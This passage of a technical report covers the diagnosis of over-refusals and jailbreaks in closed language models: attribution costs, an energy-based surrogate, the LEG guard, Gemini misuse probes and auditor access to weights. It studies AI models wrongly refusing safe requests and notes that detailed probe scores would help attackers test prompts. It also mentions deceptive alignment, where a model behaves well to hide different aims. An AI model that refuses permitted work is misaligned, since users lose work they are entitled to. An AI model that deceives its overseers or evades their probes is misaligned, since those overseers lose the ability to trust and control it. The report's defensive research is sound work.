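Exact Shapley values average over so many versions of the prompt that one reply to each is enough for the same precision, but a 20-word prompt has 2²⁰ subsets of words to test, or about 1 million. This count assumes that the defender reuses each reply wherever its subset appears. Without reuse, Naudot and colleagues' formula gives 20 × 2²⁰ calls, or about 21 million. Their sliding-window version with three words per window needs only 144 evaluations, though each would need several replies.

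Even at a standard error of 0.05, a defender should be careful with a list of 20 scores. If no word has any effect, about one of the 20 will still differ from zero by more than two standard errors. Every score also uses the same estimate of the original prompt's refusal rate, so an error in that estimate makes all the words look more important than they are, or all of them less.

Borderline prompts, with refusal rates near 0.5, take the most API calls to explain. When the refusal rate is near 0.95 both with and without a word, 38 replies per version give a standard error of 0.05 for the difference, or 798 calls for 21 versions. If removing one word lowers the rate from 0.95 to 0.05, ten replies per version will show it clearly. A defender can start with a small sample and collect more replies only for words whose removal seems to change the rate.

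Testing phrases before words also reduces the number of calls. If the 20 words form four phrases of five, the first round needs five versions of the prompt, and the second needs five more to test the words in the most important phrase. At 200 replies per version, this takes 2,000 calls. The shortcut fails when two phrases would each trigger a refusal alone.

These costs are reasonable for a failure that affects thousands of users, but not for every refused request. A defender who only wants one answer can ask a language model to rephrase the request and then send the new version, which takes two calls.

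### Paying for the queries in advance

In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) do most of the work up front. They collect prompts and replies from the closed model and train a small network to give real pairs a lower score, called energy, than mismatched ones. Some mismatched pairs combine part of a prompt with part of a reply to another prompt, so the network has to learn which sentences belong together.

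They then train a second network, the interpreter, to choose the prompt sentences that best match a given sentence of the reply. If x is the prompt, x̃ the chosen part and y the reply sentence, training minimises

$$\mathcal{E}(\tilde{x},y)-\mathcal{E}(x-\tilde{x},y)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards choosing sentences that fit the reply, and the second penalises leaving such sentences out. The last term, in which m holds the weight given to each sentence, keeps the selection small. The finished system has about 181 million parameters and explains new replies without calling the closed model again.

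Training Rezaee and colleagues' method takes 20,000 queries. They compare this with LIME, which uses 1,000 queries for a typical prompt of about 15 sentences, so their method uses fewer queries overall after 20 prompts. Leave-one-out needs 16 queries for a prompt of that length if it samples one reply per version of the prompt, so their method uses fewer only after 1,250 prompts. If leave-one-out samples 200 replies per version, their method uses fewer after seven prompts.

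To test the explanations, they had models write biographies from lists of facts. They measured how well the chosen facts alone led the model to repeat the content of a given sentence, and subtracted how well the remaining facts did. Higher is better:

| Source of the explanation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Random sentences | −0.244 | −0.283 |
| The model's own explanation | 0.066 | 0.289 |
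| New method | 0.108 | 0.228 |
| LIME, text only | 0.131 | 0.250 |

On this measure, the new method comes close to LIME even though it makes no further queries. It beats Llama's own explanations but not Gemma's. It beats both models' explanations but falls far behind LIME on two other measures, which score how similar the new text is to the original sentence and how probable that sentence remains. Asking the model is cheap, so a defender should still try that first, as the *Pando* results also suggest.

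The researchers did not run this test on GPT-4o mini, the only closed model whose replies the study set out to explain. For that model, they checked only whether the method chose the same sentences as other language models did, which shows that the explanations are plausible. They leave safety auditing to future work.

Refusals would probably be harder to explain with a network that matches the content of replies to the content of prompts, because many refusals use nearly the same words whatever the request. Many over-refused requests are also a single sentence, so the network would have only one sentence to select. The method looks more promising for long jailbreaks and documents, if its training data includes enough refusals. Because it learns from observed pairs, researchers would still need to test its choices by deleting the selected text. They would also need to collect new data after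 a major update to the closed model.

### Diagnoses and repairs at each level of access

| Access | What the defender can diagnose | What the defender can repair |
|---|---|---|
| Text only | parts of the prompt that change the refusal rate | wording, instructions, choice of model, filtering |
| Log-probabilities | the same, with far fewer calls, and how close a prompt is to refusal | the same, plus early checks on borderline prompts |
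| A separate open guard model | why the guard blocked a request, from its words and activations | the guard's training, threshold and activations |
| Probes run by the provider | usually only that the provider blocked the request | nothing directly; the provider can change the probe or the model |

A defender with only text access should choose a repair based on the cause of the failure. If one word makes the model refuse safe requests, rephrasing is a sensible choice, and it worked better than attention steering on the XSB benchmark. If a jailbreak depends on its disguise, a separate model can restate the request for a filter, as Pan and colleagues' advisor does. If neither edits nor instructions help, the defender may need another model.

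A defender can also test roughly, without access to activations, whether the model failed to recognise harm or recognised it and answered anyway. The defender sends the request again in a separate call and asks only whether answering it could cause harm. If the model recognises the harm there, its judgment can serve as a filter; otherwise, the filter has to be a different model. The test does not establish what happened during the original reply, because asking for a classification can itself change how a model represents a request.

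Log-probabilities reduce the number of API calls needed for a 20-word prompt from 4,200 to 21, if the opening tokens of the response predict refusal well. Few of the newest closed models return log-probabilities. With or without them, a surrogate model can suggest which words to test, once the defender has checked that its attributions match those of the closed model.

### A guard the defender can open

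A guard model reads each request before the main model does and blocks those it judges unsafe. The defender can run the guard locally, with access to its weights but not the main model's. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) presents a guard called LEG that also marks the words behind each decision. It comes in three sizes, with 22, 86 and 304 million parameters.

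LEG has one shared network and two small classifiers, one that classifies the whole prompt and one that classifies each word. To create training labels for the words, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o mini two leading questions about every prompt, one assuming that it was safe and the other that it was unsafe. They kept the pair of answers only if its answer didn't follow the false assumption, and then used the words that appeared in both answers. This gave word labels for 66% to 86% of the prompts, depending on the dataset.

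The largest LEG had an F1 score of 87.7% on WildGuardMix, a dataset of safe and unsafe prompts, close to the 88.9% of a guard with 7 billion parameters. The LEG took about 15 milliseconds per prompt on an Nvidia H100 chip.

The word classifier was trained on another model's labels, so it may not mark the words the prompt classifier uses. Islam and Surdeanu tested this by masking the words marked most confidently. When the largest LEG model was trained and tested on the AEGIS2.0 dataset, masking three words lowered its F1 score from 87.8% to 37.8%. On WildGuardMix, the score fell only from 88.0% to 77.7%, so the model could still detect most unsafe prompts without those words. The study did not mask random words for comparison.

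The defender can test a locally run guard directly instead of relying on the marked words. The guard gives the same score every time, so leave-one-out on a 20-word prompt takes 21 runs, or about a third of a second with the largest LEG. The defender can also use gradients, probes and activation interventions. If the guard blocks a safe request, the defender can find the cause, add similar examples to the training data and check that the change worked.

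Choosing that data matters more than the explanation. This table gives the share of XSTest's safe prompts that LEG wrongly blocked:

| Training data | LEG with 86 million parameters (%) | LEG with 304 million parameters (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AEGIS2.0 | 40.0 | 22.0 |
| WildGuardMix | 5.6 | 1.6 |
| ToxicChat | 6.8 | 11.2 |

Training the guard to mark words usually helped a little. In four of the six cases, LEG blocked fewer safe prompts than the same network trained only to classify prompts. It blocked the same number in one case and slightly more in the other.

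However, these explanations are about the guard and not the model behind it. A guard can stop harmful requests that the main model would answer, but it cannot make that model answer a safe request. If the guard wrongly blocks a share g of safe requests and the main model refuses a share m of those it receives, the total over-refusal is

$$1-(1-g)(1-m)$$

when the two errors are independent. With m at 5%, a guard that blocks 1.6% gives a total of 6.5%, and one that blocks 40% gives 43%. The defender should log the two kinds of refusal separately, because only the guard's own mistakes can be fixed by retraining it.

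### Probes run by the provider

A provider can read the activations of its own model, and at least one does so in a deployed product. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect misuse of Google's Gemini models. The experiments concern requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes need little extra computation because they use activations the model has already computed.

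The probes had the most difficulty when the kind of input changed. Probes that worked on short prompts did poorly on long ones, where a harmful passage may make up little of the text. New ways of combining evidence across tokens helped with length, but doing well on other kinds of input also required more varied training data. This agrees with results from open models, where probes often failed on unfamiliar datasets.

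Kramár and colleagues got the best balance of accuracy and compute by pairing probes with a language model prompted to act as a classifier. In such a system, a probe can check all traffic and send only doubtful cases to the slower classifier. If it sends 5% of traffic, the classifier uses a twentieth of the compute it would need to check everything.

Provider-run probes can catch harmful requests that the main model would answer, which is useful even if nobody knows exactly what they detect. But they also add another possible source of over-refusal. A customer who deletes words from a prompt and counts refusals is then testing the model and the probes together. If the API marks blocked requests with a separate code, the customer can tell which of the two to investigate. A provider could also return the category of suspected harm or offer a way to appeal, although detailed scores would help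 attackers test their prompts.

### Wider access for auditors

Another option is to give independent auditors more access than customers have. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can use a model's weights, activations and gradients can find failures that queries miss, study the model's internal workings and test how fine-tuning changes it. They also want auditors to see information about training, deployment and the developer's own evaluations.

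With such access, an auditor could settle questions about refusal failures that a customer can only investigate indirectly. The auditor could measure the harm and refusal signals during a successful jailbreak, then change each one to see whether the model refuses. With access to the separate parts of the system, the auditor could also tell whether the model or a filter blocked a request. Barez and colleagues add the broader reason that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well to hide different aims.

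Access to a model's weights does not guarantee a better diagnosis. In *AuditBench*, a prompting tool outperformed tools that used the model's internals. Weight access is most clearly useful for experiments that queries cannot replace, such as activation interventions and fine-tuning.

Giving auditors access to a model's weights and gradients also carries risks. Stolen weights would let someone remove the model's safety training, and gradients make it easier to design attacks. Providers also have trade secrets to protect, and they would have to pay for staff and secure computing. Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards. Auditors could run approved analyses through a special interface without downloading the weights, or work at a secure site under a confidentiality agreement.

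These safeguards involve trade-offs. An interface limited to a few approved analyses may exclude the one an auditor needs, but an interface that returns raw activations reveals more about the model. Casper and colleagues also ask auditors to state what access they had, so readers can judge how much a clean result means. The report would be most useful to a customer if it named the model version and the filters tested, since a later change to either could alter which requests the system refuses.
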